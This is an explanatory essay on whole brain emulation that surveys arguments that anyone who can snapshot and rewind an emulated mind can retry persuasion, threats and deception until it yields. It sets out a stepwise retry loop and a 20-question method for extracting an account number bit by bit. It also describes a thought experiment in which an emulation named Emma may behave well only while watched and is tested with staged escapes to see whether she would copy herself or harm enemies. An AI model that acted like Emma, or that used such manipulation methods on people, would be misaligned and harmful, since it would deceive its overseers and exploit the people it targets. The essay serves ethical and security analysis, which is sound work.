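# Rewinding an emulated mind and retrying until it gives way

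## What it means to save, restore and retry a mind

Whole brain emulation is the hypothetical practice of running a particular person's brain as software, accurately enough that the software behaves as the person would. The resulting mind is also called an upload, an em or a digital person. Nobody has emulated a human being or is close to doing so. Part of the literature on emulation concerns a weakness of minds that run on computers. Whoever controls the computer can save the emulation's state, try to persuade, frighten or trick it into something, and if that fails, restore the saved state and try again. The emulation remembers nothing of the failed attempt, while the person controlling it can use what they learned.

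Opinions differ on how much this matters. One view is that enough retries would get almost any response from almost anyone. Another is that retrying adds little to the power that controlling the hardware already gives. A third, more optimistic view is that a mind that can go back to an earlier state is easier for others to trust. All three start from the same technical picture.

### From a brain to a file

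*Whole brain emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a roadmap for emulating a brain, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveys progress. The plan is to scan a brain, build a model from the scan, and run the model. Technicians chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into sections often just tens of nanometres thick, and image each section finely enough to show single synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another. Software traces the neurons from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. Modellers then write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs. Ideally, they fit the equations' parameters, such as the strength of each synapse, to recordings from living tissue. Finally, a computer runs the model and connects it to a real or virtual body, so that it can receive light and sound and produce speech and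 movement.

Zanichelli and colleagues define a simulation as something that only has to match a brain's outputs, while an emulation must also reproduce, at some chosen level of detail, the internal causes of those outputs. Their example of a mere simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would either recall the event or report that it couldn't. The difference matters for rewinding because someone who finds the words that move a true emulation has learned something about the person, but with the diary model they would mostly have learned about the model.

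In 2026 all this works, in part, for very small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues found complete wiring maps for roundworms and fruit flies, but no animal in which anyone had recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons individually and simultaneously. In September, Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) announced the largest map so far, which covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, some 166,000 neurons according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 fly neurons steering a virtual body that moves towards food, stops to groom, and eats. Separately trained controllers move the legs, though, and the model largely lacks learning, hormones and states such as hunger. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed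 how little lifelike movement proves by connecting a worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body and training an artificial network to translate between the two, which produced realistic fly walking. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, adds that a wiring map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength or delay, and concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of cortex. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 run at Fudan University that simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of natural speed, with the wiring extrapolated from an MRI scan. Schons still finds it plausible that people alive now will see a human brain running on a computer, probably within a few decades.

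These emulations do not learn, so they form no memories that rewinding could erase. Rewinding in the sense meant here would require far better emulations.

### Snapshots and rewinding

A running emulation is a very large set of numbers and the rules for updating them. Some of the numbers change slowly, such as the strengths of the synapses, where most neuroscientists think long-term memory is stored. Others change from one millisecond to the next, such as the voltage across each cell's membrane. The computer needs all of these numbers, and nothing else about the past, to work out the next moment, so a copy of them contains everything in the emulation's history that can still affect what it does.

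Such a copy is called a snapshot. Rewinding an emulation means stopping it and restarting it from an earlier snapshot, so it retains nothing from after that snapshot was taken.

The files would be large but practical to store. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse neuron would take 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory and a whole mouse brain one or two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. At the same rate, a human brain would take 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, a modest amount for a data centre. That figure is rough and may be a large underestimate, since nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation requires. The raw images from the scan would take about a million times more space, but they aren't needed once the model exists.

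A careful attacker would also save the emulation's surroundings. If the virtual room has a clock on the wall or a half-finished letter on the desk, these have to be restored too, or the emulation may notice. Restoring does not undo anything outside the computer, so a friend who got a message from the emulation during a discarded run still has it.

None of this is sinister in itself. Sandberg and Bostrom count backup copies among the attractions of emulation. In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg imagined an emulation that risks its life, is destroyed, and returns from a backup "minus the memories since last backup". For someone who chose this arrangement, it is a kind of insurance. The trouble starts when somebody else decides when and why to restore the emulation.

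### The loop

Suppose the target is an emulation of a company's former treasurer, who knows a passphrase and does not want to give it up. The attacker proceeds like this:

1. Save a snapshot of the treasurer at some convenient moment, say just after breakfast.
2. Make an attempt: start a run from the snapshot with a chosen set of inputs. Perhaps a colleague appears and asks for the passphrase because of an emergency.
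3. Observe what the treasurer says and does.
4. Record the inputs and the response, including near misses. Did the treasurer hesitate? At which sentence?
5. Restore the snapshot.
6. Change the inputs in the light of the record, and go back to step 2.

Let *s* be the snapshot, *x*₁ the first set of inputs and *y*₁ the response to it. After *n* attempts the attacker has a record of *n* pairs, (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*xₙ*, *yₙ*), and can use all of them to choose the next input. The treasurer receives that input in state *s*, the same state in which it received *x*₁. A person who has seen through three false emergencies will be suspicious of a fourth, but the treasurer remembers none of the earlier attempts.

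Resetting also sets the attacker back, because it erases the target's fatigue, familiarity and any trust the attacker has built up, along with the suspicion. The attacker can therefore wear a target down only within a single attempt. Saving a later snapshot partly solves this. If a run goes well for an hour and then fails, the attacker can save a new snapshot at the end of the good hour and retry from there. The treasurer then remembers the friendly hour but nothing after it.

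When an attempt works, the attacker may take the passphrase and stop. If the aim is lasting cooperation, the attacker lets the successful run continue, and the treasurer remembers a single conversation in which it was asked for something and agreed.

### Parallel copies, amnesia and editing

Running many copies in parallel is partly equivalent to rewinding one. An attacker could start a hundred copies from one snapshot, give each a different input, and end up with the same hundred entries in the record as if they had rewound a hundred times with those inputs. But the attacker would have to choose all the inputs before seeing any response, so they couldn't use one attempt to improve the next. Parallel copies do save time. At the speed of the Fudan run, a five-minute conversation takes ten hours, so a hundred in a row would take about six weeks. Running all hundred at once would take ten hours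 but require 1.4 million graphics processors. A well-equipped attacker would presumably combine the two methods by running a batch, studying the results, and using them to design the next batch.

Rewinding an emulated mind erases much more than ordinary amnesia does. Someone who has forgotten an interrogation because of a drug or an injury may still be tired or bruised from it, or uneasy around the interrogator without knowing why. The date will also have changed, and other people may mention what happened. Rewinding removes the traces in the body and in habit as thoroughly as it removes the conscious memory. It also lets the attacker compare attempts in a way that an amnesiac's interrogator cannot, because both attempts begin from the same state and any difference in outcome must come from the inputs or from chance.

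Editing changes the mind itself. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, imagines a device hidden in a person's body that lets somebody else alter that person's moods, intelligence and whole personality at the press of a button. An attacker who only rewinds makes no such changes. The treasurer who gives up the passphrase is the same person who sat down to breakfast, with the same values and intelligence, and really would give that answer under that treatment. This makes the answer harder to dismiss as something the attacker manufactured, which is one reason why the loop raises questions that tampering does not.

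### Four levels of access

The table lists the powers an attacker might have over an emulation. Each row includes the powers in the rows above it.

| Access | What the attacker can do | Nearest familiar thing |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Send inputs and see the outputs | An interview or an exchange of letters |
| Save and restore | Take snapshots and rewind to them | Reloading a saved game |
| Reading | Inspect the numbers inside the emulation | A brain scan that covers every cell |
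| Writing | Change those numbers | Drugs or surgery, with far finer control |

From here on, "attacker" means someone who can only save and restore the mind. Someone who can copy a file can usually open and alter it too, but that is of little use to a person who cannot interpret it. Schons notes that nobody yet understands how the firing of neurons relates to personality, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe inferring a circuit's function from its structure as an unsolved problem. Saving and restoring require no neuroscience, so an attacker can restore the mind and try a different opening line without knowing which of its 86 billion neurons bear on loyalty.

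Computer scientists would call this attacker's method black-box search, which means looking for an input that produces the output they want while seeing only the outputs. Each attempt on the emulation is one query in the search.

### Exact replay and fresh randomness

A digital computer that starts from the same state, with the same inputs and the same random numbers, does the same thing again. An emulation may well need random numbers because real neurons are noisy. For example, a synapse sometimes fails to release its chemical signal when an impulse arrives. Programs usually generate these numbers with a formula that turns a starting value, called the seed, into a long series that looks random. If the snapshot includes the current state of that formula, the noise repeats too, and the emulated treasurer hesitates at the same word every time.

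Repeating a run exactly takes some care. The inputs have to arrive at the same instants each time, which is possible with a recording but not with a live interrogator. Large computers also split sums among many processors, and if the order of addition varies, so does the rounding. In a network as complex as a brain, a difference in the last decimal place could grow until the emulated mind says a different sentence. Programmers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows the computation.

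When the noise is frozen, repeating a failed input on the same snapshot produces the same failure, so the attacker must change the input on each new attempt. Once a series of inputs works, it becomes a script that will work on that snapshot every time anyone replays it.

If each run instead uses fresh random numbers, the same words put to the same mind, restored to the same moment, may get a refusal on one run and consent on the next. The attacker then has to repeat an input several times to estimate how often it works, since a script that succeeded once may have been lucky. But the attacker can also exploit the randomness, because an answer that the target gives one time in a thousand is likely to turn up within a few thousand tries. Whoever controls the computer can generally choose whether to reuse the same random numbers or generate new ones.

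In either case, a script's test results apply only to the snapshot it was tested on. The script may still work on the same treasurer a week later, after a bad night or a warning from a friend, but the tests don't guarantee it.

### Early warnings

Sandberg (2014) wrote in *Ethics of brain emulations*, in a passage that Chomanski quotes, that anybody with access to the system can erase or change an emulation's software and mental states. Sandberg added that emulations can suffer "undetectable violations such as illicit copying". Undetectable copying matters more here than erasure or alteration. Reading a file leaves the original unchanged, so a thief could copy the treasurer, run the loop on the copy in another building, and come back with a script while the original carried on with its day. Preventing this depends partly on whether the computers that run emulations can be made secure at all,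 which Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) treated as an open question.

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, came closer to discussing rewinding. They consider a conscious AI, not necessarily a copy of anyone's brain, that lives in a simulated world. The manager of that world, they write, might "change the past by going back to a save point", adjust the inhabitants' psychology and bring them back from the dead. They conclude that a person with a god's powers over such beings also has a god's obligations, including a duty to see that they do not suffer needlessly.

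Chomanski groups both warnings under vulnerability. He starts from a definition on which one party is vulnerable to another when it needs something in order to flourish, can get it only from the other party, and that party is free to withhold it. By that measure emulations resemble very small children, except that they have adult minds and may stay vulnerable for as long as they exist. The definition fits deletion and neglect well but fits the loop less well, because the attacker need not withhold anything, and the treasurer might be comfortable and politely treated in every run. None of these passages discusses going back to the save point to ask again, which Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has singled out as a danger to digital people.

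## The view that retries can win almost any response

Christiano (2021), in *Secure homes for digital people*, describes a way to encrypt an emulation together with a virtual home that it controls. The computer's owner could still run the program and send it messages, but couldn't read or alter the emulation's thoughts, or decide what it sees and feels. The emulation could refuse to hear a visitor, or pause itself for as long as it liked.

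Christiano argues that even this resident would not be safe from rewinding. The encryption guarantees only that every run is one the program could legitimately have had. An attacker can still try different inputs on a snapshot, perhaps a billion of them. The resident may be on guard in nearly all of these runs, but the attacker needs only one situation in which it isn't, and can then "escalate from there". Christiano concludes that the home would protect its resident from the worst abuses but leave it open to extreme manipulation, and then looks for remedies in special hardware.

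The setting strengthens the argument. This attacker can't edit or torture the resident, so whatever they get must come from choosing inputs and retrying.

The treasurer who won't give up a passphrase shows how escalation might work. It refuses to discuss the passphrase with colleagues, auditors and police officers. But in one run an old friend calls to reminisce, and the treasurer mentions that it has always picked its passwords from a favourite novel. That isn't the passphrase, but the attacker can save a new snapshot at that moment. The next thousand attempts start with the treasurer relaxed, talking to somebody it trusts, and already on the subject of passwords. People with ordinary brains have careless moments too, but an attacker can't go back to one and try again from there.

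Bostrom and Shulman (2023) raise a similar worry about copies in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. Their list of ways in which advanced technology could make minds easier to change includes experiments on exact copies of a digital mind. Such experiments could find its psychological weaknesses and perfect attacks, which somebody could then use on an entire "copy clan", meaning all the copies that descend from one original. They put their propositions forward tentatively and give this one a single sentence, but it is easy to see why copies would help. A psychologist who wants to know which of two appeals works better on a particular person can't try both under the same conditions, since by the second trial the person has heard the first. Psychologists usually test many people instead, which shows which appeal works better on average. With copies, the experimenter can change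 one sentence, keep everything else the same, and learn which version works better on this particular person.

### Persuasion

Persuasion here means giving the target reasons, rather than threatening or lying to it. Real attempts would mix all three, but rewinding helps with each in a different way.

A failed argument usually makes the next one harder, because the listener now knows what the speaker wants, has already said no, and may stick to that answer out of pride. After a rewind, only the attacker remembers the objection. Suppose the company really needs the money to pay its staff. If the treasurer objects that only the board can authorise a payment, the attacker can open the next run by explaining why the board can't meet in time. If the treasurer then worries about who will audit the payment, the attacker can rewind again and address that too before the treasurer raises it. The treasurer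 experiences a single conversation with an unusually well-prepared colleague.

Retrying also affects which arguments win. Someone with time for only two or three arguments will probably choose ones they believe. An attacker who tries thousands and keeps whichever one works is selecting for its effect on the treasurer, and a bad argument whose flaw the treasurer tends to miss can work as well as a sound one. The more arguments the attacker tries, the weaker the treasurer's agreement is as evidence that the winning argument is correct.

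Retries can also win consent. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent does not reliably protect digital minds, even ones as capable as a human adult, particularly where somebody has engineered the consent. The obvious way to engineer it is to edit the mind, but rewinding could also work. If the treasurer refuses nine hundred times and agrees once, the attacker can delete the refusals and let the last run continue. The treasurer will then sincerely confirm that somebody asked it only once and it agreed.

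### Coercion

When a victim defies a blackmailer, the blackmailer has to either carry out the threat, which may be costly or dangerous, or back down and lose credibility. An attacker who can rewind can instead restore the treasurer to its state at breakfast and try a different threat. The treasurer won't remember the first one, so the attacker loses no credibility. After enough runs, the attacker may know whether the treasurer fears most for itself, its reputation or its sister, and whether the threat works better at the start of the conversation or after an hour of kindness.

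The treasurer will take a threat more seriously if it has just watched the attacker carry one out. To keep that advantage, the attacker would take a snapshot right afterward and restore the treasurer to it before each further demand.

In Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), an economist's attempt to work out what a society of emulations would be like, most emulations fear that someone will steal their minds and torture them, enslave them or expose their secrets. An attacker who holds a stolen copy can make such threats credible because they can carry them out on the spot.

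Rewinding makes coercion easier for the attacker, but it may not reduce the harm. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once. If they are right, an attacker who hurts the treasurer in a hundred runs has caused a hundred episodes of pain, even though the treasurer in the next run remembers none of them.

### Deception

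Lies tend to fail when the target checks something. Suppose the attacker impersonates the finance director, and the treasurer asks where the two of them had dinner after last year's audit. The attacker doesn't know, so the attempt fails, but the attacker has learned what the treasurer asks when it is slightly suspicious. In the next run, someone the treasurer has no reason to doubt brings up the dinner, and the treasurer talks about the restaurant. In the run after that, the attacker poses as the finance director again and mentions the restaurant before the treasurer can ask.

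Retrying only works against checks whose answers the attacker can find out. If the treasurer insists on a digital signature from the finance director, the attacker needs the director's secret key. The treasurer has never seen that key, so repeating the conversation can't reveal it.

The most elaborate example of deception by rewinding is a thought experiment in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025). A company builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. It wants to know what Emma would do if she were free, but she might behave well in the laboratory to improve her chances of release. So the company repeatedly tricks her into believing that she has escaped into the real world, and gives her apparent opportunities to copy herself, change her own goals or exterminate her enemies. When she chooses badly, the company erases her memory,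 adjusts her parameters and tests her again. Erasing her memory keeps the trick usable, since an Emma who remembered several fake escapes would have good reason to doubt the next one.

The company also looks for the state of mind in which Emma works best. For many office tasks, it finds that she is most productive when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice holiday. Bradley and Saad ask whether anyone could justify treating a mind this way, and they don't offer Emma as a prediction. Her story also shows little about how far rewinding alone would get, because the company edits her whenever rewinding isn't enough.

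### Twenty harmless answers

In these examples the attacker has to overcome the target's resistance, but some secrets can leak without that. Christiano points out that a resident of the secure home could have told the outside world things and then been reset, so that it no longer remembers telling them. Such a mind can't keep track of how much it has revealed.

Suppose the treasurer knows which of 1,048,576 accounts holds the company's reserves. It would never reveal the account number, but it is willing to answer one yes-or-no question about it truthfully per conversation, since that would still leave about half a million possible accounts. When yes and no are equally likely, the answer carries one bit of information. The accounts are numbered from 0 to 1,048,575, and each number can be written in binary as 20 digits, each either 0 or 1.

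In the first run, the attacker asks a question that settles the last binary digit, which shows whether the number is odd. The attacker writes down the treasurer's answer and rewinds. In the second run, a different question settles the second-last digit. After 20 runs the attacker has all 20 digits, which are enough to single out one account because they can distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 numbers.

The treasurer kept to its rule in every run. Each time, it gave away one bit, and as far as it knew, 524,288 accounts were still possible. If it had remembered the earlier questions, it could have worked out that ten answers leave 1,024 accounts and nineteen leave only two, and it would presumably have stopped well before that. The attacker also doesn't have to wait for one answer before choosing the next question, so 20 copies running side by side could give away the account number in the time one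 conversation takes.

Longer secrets don't take many more runs to extract. Six words drawn at random from a list of 7,776 make a passphrase with about 2 × 10²³ possibilities. That is far too many to guess, but 78 truthful yes-or-no answers would identify the passphrase.

Hanson once proposed using this sort of one-bit answer to protect secrets. In Hanson's *Bits Of Secrets*, somebody wants to convince an associate to skip a party without revealing the reason, which is that the associate's former partner will be there. The two have their minds copied into a sealed box, where one copy explains everything to the associate's copy. The associate's copy then chooses "yes" or "no", only this bit goes to the two originals, and the box and its contents are erased. If the box also revealed how long the conversation took, or how confident the associate's copy was, that copy could use the extra bits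 to leak more of the secret, so Hanson proposed that every box run for a standard time. He also suggested a judge who is hard to hurt and can void the result, in case one copy uses the privacy of the box to threaten the other.

These precautions limit what comes out of one box, but an associate who could ask for 20 boxes, with a different question for each, would get 20 bits. The treasurer is worse off than Hanson's copies because its attacker has no reason to include a judge or to consider only the answer. A pause before "no" can also be informative, so the attacker may well need fewer than 20 runs.

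### Results that last and scripts that work again

An account number, a password or a signed contract is useful to the attacker whatever happens to the treasurer afterwards, so an attacker who wants something like this needs to succeed only once. It doesn't matter if the same words would never work again or if the treasurer would have regretted it a minute later. The digital signature on the contract will still pass verification after the attacker has erased the run in which the treasurer signed.

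The most valuable thing a target could hand over is its own code. Christiano accepts that the resident of a secure home might be persuaded to output its source code, and thinks this is particularly plausible if the attacker can rewind and replay it. The resident could prepare by making itself unable to inspect its own code, or by restricting itself in other ways, but Christiano expects that enough persuasion could probably still get it into trouble. An attacker with an unprotected copy could read the mind, edit it and run it in any conditions, despite the encryption around the original.

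Other attackers would want a script that works on other copies. Bostrom and Shulman have this in mind when they write about a whole copy clan. If ten thousand copies of the same accountant work for different firms, an attacker who needs a million attempts to find a good script has made only a hundred per accountant. Bostrom and Shulman note that cyberattackers might favour attacking many targets at once, because the targets share vulnerabilities, of which copies of one mind would be an extreme case, and because spreading an attack takes little effort.

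But the ten thousand accountants will have had different bosses and bad weeks since they were copied, so a script tested on one snapshot may fail on many of them. A script that relies on a lasting trait, such as deference to auditors, should work on more of them than one that relies on the accountant's mood on a particular morning.

The short story "Lena" (2021), by the British programmer Sam Hughes under the pen name qntm, takes the form of an encyclopedia article about the first runnable snapshot of a human brain. People all over the world start the snapshot afresh whenever they have work for it, and over the years they have learned that the emulated man cooperates best if they tell him it is the second quarter of 2033. An earlier date makes him suspicious because the simulation works too well, and a much later one makes him ask what has happened in the world. The story is fiction, so it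 isn't evidence about real minds, but it suggests that a successful script might depend on a detail as dull as the right date instead of a brilliant argument.

### What the view depends on

Retrying is useless if no input produces the response that the attacker wants. In Christiano's *Universality and security amplification*, which is about making AI systems safer, an attack is a sequence of messages that causes an agent to stop behaving cooperatively, and each individual has a simplest possible attack. Christiano hopes that sufficiently simple questions are all safe. For emulations, this would mean that everybody has a breaking point but some breaking points are very hard to find. Even a billion inputs may not be enough to find them, since thirty either-or choices about how to conduct a conversation allow more than a billion versions. Some requests may also have no breaking point. A treasurer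 who never knew the passphrase can't reveal it, and perhaps some parents would not betray their children whatever anyone said.

The attacker also has to recognise success. Anyone can check a signature, but a passphrase is harder to verify because the treasurer might invent one. The attacker would have to try it on the real account, which may lock after three wrong guesses and would stay locked even if the treasurer were rewound. Loyalty is harder still to verify, because an emulation that claims to have changed sides may be pretending, and the attacker might discover this only after relying on it. Emma's makers stage false escapes for this reason.

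Hanson expects emulations to be able to afford a stored copy of themselves at least every five minutes of their own time, so snapshots should cost less than running the mind. A billion five-minute conversations would give the target about 9,500 years of experience. At the speed of the Fudan simulation, running them one after another would take more than a million years. But in Bradley and Saad's story, set in the 2080s, the company puts Emma through some ten million years of experience in just under two calendar years. At that rate, an attacker could run the billion conversations in less than a day.

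## The view that control of the hardware is the real issue

On another view, the main problem is control of the emulation's file and the hardware, and rewinding adds little to it. Someone who can hold a billion conversations with the treasurer in a day must already have the treasurer's file and the machines to run it on. The owner of the computer can also delete the treasurer, pause it for a century, hurt it or, with enough neuroscience, rewrite it. Taking away the power to rewind would leave the owner with all these other powers, so the question is who controls the machine and what rules bind them.

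Much of the writing on emulation assumes something like this. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead or dying for possible revival, describes the personal danger of emulation as having one's mind run on a system controlled by someone who may not have one's interests at heart. It adds that this might worry people more if they think the emulation would really be them.

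In a reply to Hanson, the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) goes further and predicts that a large majority of emulations would in effect be slaves. Employers would make a few dozen copies of a worker, give them life-or-death incentives, and see what they accomplished. They would then order all the other copies to match that performance or suffer horrible pain. (Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious, and on that assumption calls this a great outcome.) Employers in this scheme don't search for the right words to say, but they still use the test copies to learn what a worker can do. Caplan thinks that not knowing this is the only selfish reason not to enslave one. In a comment under Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey doubted that owners would know so much, because fast emulations might live through three or four years between a human owner's daily checks.

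### Plan A

Christiano, whose proposal for a secure home supplied the main argument that retries are dangerous, partly agrees that control of the hardware comes first. A reader of the essay asked why anyone would let a stranger host them instead of keeping physical control of their own machine, as people with ordinary bodies more or less do. "That's plan A", Christiano replied. Christiano guessed that most digital people would live in densely packed "cities" to talk to each other at a reasonable speed. This would probably put them at the mercy of whoever controlled the infrastructure, but Christiano expected them to rely on trust rather than "wacky cryptographic schemes". Another reply described the essay's subject as a fun cryptography problem and possible material for science fiction.

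Plan A might isolate a fast emulation if its machine is kept away from cities. According to *The Age of Em*, emulations running at a thousand times human speed must be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality, because signals from further away arrive too late. A fast treasurer whose locked machine was in a remote farmhouse would be too far from other emulations to meet them this way. At ordinary human speed the limit would be 15,000 kilometres, so an emulation content with that speed could keep its machine almost anywhere on Earth.

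Christiano's replies are about how often an emulation would fall into an attacker's hands. He doesn't withdraw the claim about what an attacker could do with one, and that claim could be true even if most emulations are never captured.

### Whether editing makes retries unnecessary

If the owner can change the parameters of the emulated treasurer, a billion conversations seem unnecessary, because the owner could increase its trust in strangers and ask once. Bostrom and Shulman list direct reprogramming of a digital mind's goals separately from experiments on its copies.

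Making an emulated mind more trusting requires knowing which parts of the brain produce trust. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* divides the work of emulation into scanning a brain and "functionalization", which means finding the rules by which neurons compute and how these rules change over time. Someone could do both without learning which connections make the treasurer suspicious, just as a typesetter who knows no Finnish can copy a Finnish novel letter by letter but couldn't make its hero more trusting. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, a page by the organisation Carboncopies, also suggests that emulation need not depend on a better understanding of the brain's algorithms.

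Hanson bases a forecast on this gap. *The Age of Em* assumes that brains remain poorly understood when people first copy them, so nobody can usefully reorganise an emulation beyond "a limited set of tweaks". Hanson imagines a time when a thousand useful tweaks exist. Those might be enough for an employer who wants an alert worker, but there is little reason to expect any of them to make a particular treasurer reveal a passphrase.

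Retrying requires no neuroscience. On Hanson's assumption, that makes it a more effective way to get a particular response from a particular person than editing the treasurer's file, which would mostly damage it.

Even crude editing would depend on rewinding. An attacker could strengthen a few thousand synapses at random, see whether the treasurer becomes more trusting or has a seizure, and restore the snapshot before trying a different set. Without the snapshot, the first bad guess might ruin the only copy. Presumably people would discover some of Hanson's tweaks this way.

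Some of the owner's other powers need no neuroscience either. Anyone can delete a file or stop a program, and an owner who controls the virtual body can cause pain through it. According to Hanson's *The Future of Slavery*, a short review of the literature on slavery, pain is the usual way to force people to do specific things they dislike. If the treasurer would give up the passphrase to stop the pain, and the owner doesn't mind inflicting it, retries add little. But pain suits tasks that an overseer can specify and check. An owner who wants the treasurer's honest opinion of the accounts, or a relaxed telephone call that reassures the board, needs the treasurer to be willing, or at least to believe it is. By retrying, the owner could find a conversation that brings this about.

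The objection that editing makes retries unnecessary is weakest in the early years of emulation and should get stronger as neuroscience improves. Once the owner can read a passphrase directly from the synapses, there is no point in coaxing it out of the emulated mind.

### Stolen files and stolen processors

How long those early years last depends on which research comes first. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that this order probably also matters to whether emulation would be catastrophic for the world. They think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, while processors are slow, because its effects would be more gradual. It may also be safer if people scan brains before fully understanding them, because there would be more emulations at the start, though they call this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario. If they are right,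 retrying would matter most under the order that is safer for the world, because owners could copy minds before they could edit them skilfully.

Eckersley and Sandberg also link the danger to whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in processor time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if processor time is easy to steal. Whether researchers should publish their methods and software also depends on security. Openness helps if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, but may be more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively favour openness.

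A thief who has no computers would need to steal processor time as well as the treasurer's file, and secure processors would keep that thief from holding a billion conversations. They would do much less against a thief who owns a data centre and has stolen only the file, particularly if twenty truthful answers are enough. Openness would also help the thief with the data centre, because the published software would include the program needed to run the file.

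### Owners, protectors and inspectors

Even a secure machine has an owner. Hanson treats control of a person's pain, actions and income as three separate property rights, and a slave as someone for whom another person owns all three. An emulation could hold all three rights and still have no say over who copies or restores it. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson considers a right to veto copies, and suggests that emulations who have it will feel a stronger ownership of their existence. On slavery, he relies more on economics, expecting competition to push almost all wages to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware, which removes most of the profit from owning slaves. This should reassure emulations valued for their labor more than a treasurer who knows a passphrase. The passphrase is worth the same whatever the going wage, and a thief has to pay the treasurer's running costs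 only until they have it.

Property and contract rights also depend on courts willing to enforce them. Marinotti and Lubin (2021) discuss *Upload*, a television series in which the company Horizen scans dying customers and charges monthly fees to host their minds. The hero accepts the terms of service on a hospital gurney, giving up legal personhood, the right to own property and the ability to make contracts. The terms bind him forever, but he has no recourse if Horizen breaks them. Courts can ordinarily refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms, but those in the series don't seem to consider the mistreatment of uploads grossly unfair. Caplan expects something similar in reality because he thinks people feel little sympathy for anything they don't regard as human.

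Chomanski looks for rules that would work even if people had little sympathy. He treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. Someone is less vulnerable when more independent people can supply what they need, and when each of those people has less freedom to withhold it. To show why this matters, he imagines a genie who visits a man named Balthasar. The genie will turn a frozen embryo, which would otherwise never develop, into a child with a good chance of a decent life. But the child will carry a hidden device that can alter its personality or kill it, and only Balthasar will control the device.

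Chomanski thinks it would be permissible for Balthasar to accept in a world where everyone reliably does what justice requires, but not in a world of selfish people who enjoy cruelty. Real people fall somewhere in between, so whether it is permissible to create emulations depends on how one can expect others to use their power over the emulations.

This also applies to those who would protect emulations. Chomanski considers licensing the creators of emulations, but objects that interest groups could capture the licensing body. He also considers an agency like child protective services, but cites studies in which such agencies' investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. He finds little solid evidence on whether the ethics boards that oversee research are effective. Sandberg had proposed that emulations should have legal protection for their hardware, or own it, "since it is in a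 sense their physical bodies". Chomanski replies that the same sort of imperfect people would have to enforce that.

His alternative is competition. Emulations that earn an income could pay firms to protect them, and could leave a firm that did it badly. They might also choose their citizenship, so that governments competed for their taxes. Firms would have a financial reason to watch each other, because each could gain the clients that another mistreated.

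Rewinding would undermine this market. A client will want to leave a firm that has hurt it, but it won't know if the firm has rewound it. If the treasurer decides to leave, a firm with access to its file can restore it to the previous morning and try different arguments for staying. A rival firm with a stolen copy could rehearse its sales pitch on the copy until it signed up, then use the same pitch on the original. The treasurer's choice of protector would then be poor evidence of which firm protects it best. Competition could still help if one firm ran the treasurer and an independent firm counted the runs, though that depends partly on technical protection.

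Bostrom and Shulman favor more centralized control. They argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing digital minds, including by monitoring privately owned computers. Otherwise minds could be imprisoned, copied, manipulated or murdered "helplessly and invisibly" inside a machine. They suggest a counterpart to child protective services, an institution whose record Chomanski finds discouraging. They hope to limit the loss of privacy by using inspectors who forget what they saw, but concede that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

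### Who would complain?

Rewinding can hide the use of several of the owner's other powers, which is a serious difficulty for the claim that it adds little to them. Most abuses of an emulation leave somebody with a reason to go to the police. If the owner deletes an emulation, its friends stop hearing from it, and if the owner pauses it for a year, it notices the wrong date when it wakes up. An emulation that has been tortured remembers the torture, unless the owner then rewinds it to a state from before the torture.

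One of Christiano's readers proposed a trusted agency that would check regularly that every resident was running, and punish hosts who couldn't show that each one was getting processor time. This would catch a deletion or an endless pause, but it would miss an attack on a stolen copy, because the original treasurer would still be running normally. Proving that nobody had a second copy would mean looking inside every machine that could run one, which is why Bostrom and Shulman's proposal has to be so far-reaching.

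In a footnote, Chomanski says he expects the creation of emulations to be hard to hide because it would require so many people and resources. He suggests that protection firms might find clandestine laboratories by monitoring energy use. That could work at first. At the speed of the Fudan simulation, asking the treasurer twenty questions, each in a separate five-minute conversation, would occupy 14,000 graphics processors for more than eight days, long enough for someone to notice the energy bill. At the rate at which Bradley and Saad's fictional company runs Emma, the same conversations would take about a thousandth of a second. Energy monitoring would probably miss a search that short on cheap hardware.

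Chomanski's proposal for emulated animals may be a better remedy. Because a cat can't complain or hire a lawyer, he would let other people sue on its behalf and keep part of the damages. The treasurer is in much the same position when it can't remember a run. The loop leaves evidence, though, because the attacker has to record the attempts to learn from them. A technician with access to that record could bring a case, and the reward might persuade one to. Chomanski admits that such rewards would give plaintiffs an interest in abuse taking place, and suggests that companies insuring the creators against lawsuits might help limit the temptation.

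If the attacker is also an emulation, the court may have another source of evidence. *The Age of Em* predicts that archived copies of emulations will help the law establish what somebody knew and intended. An old snapshot of the attacker might remember planning the attack.

### Consent on the thousandth attempt

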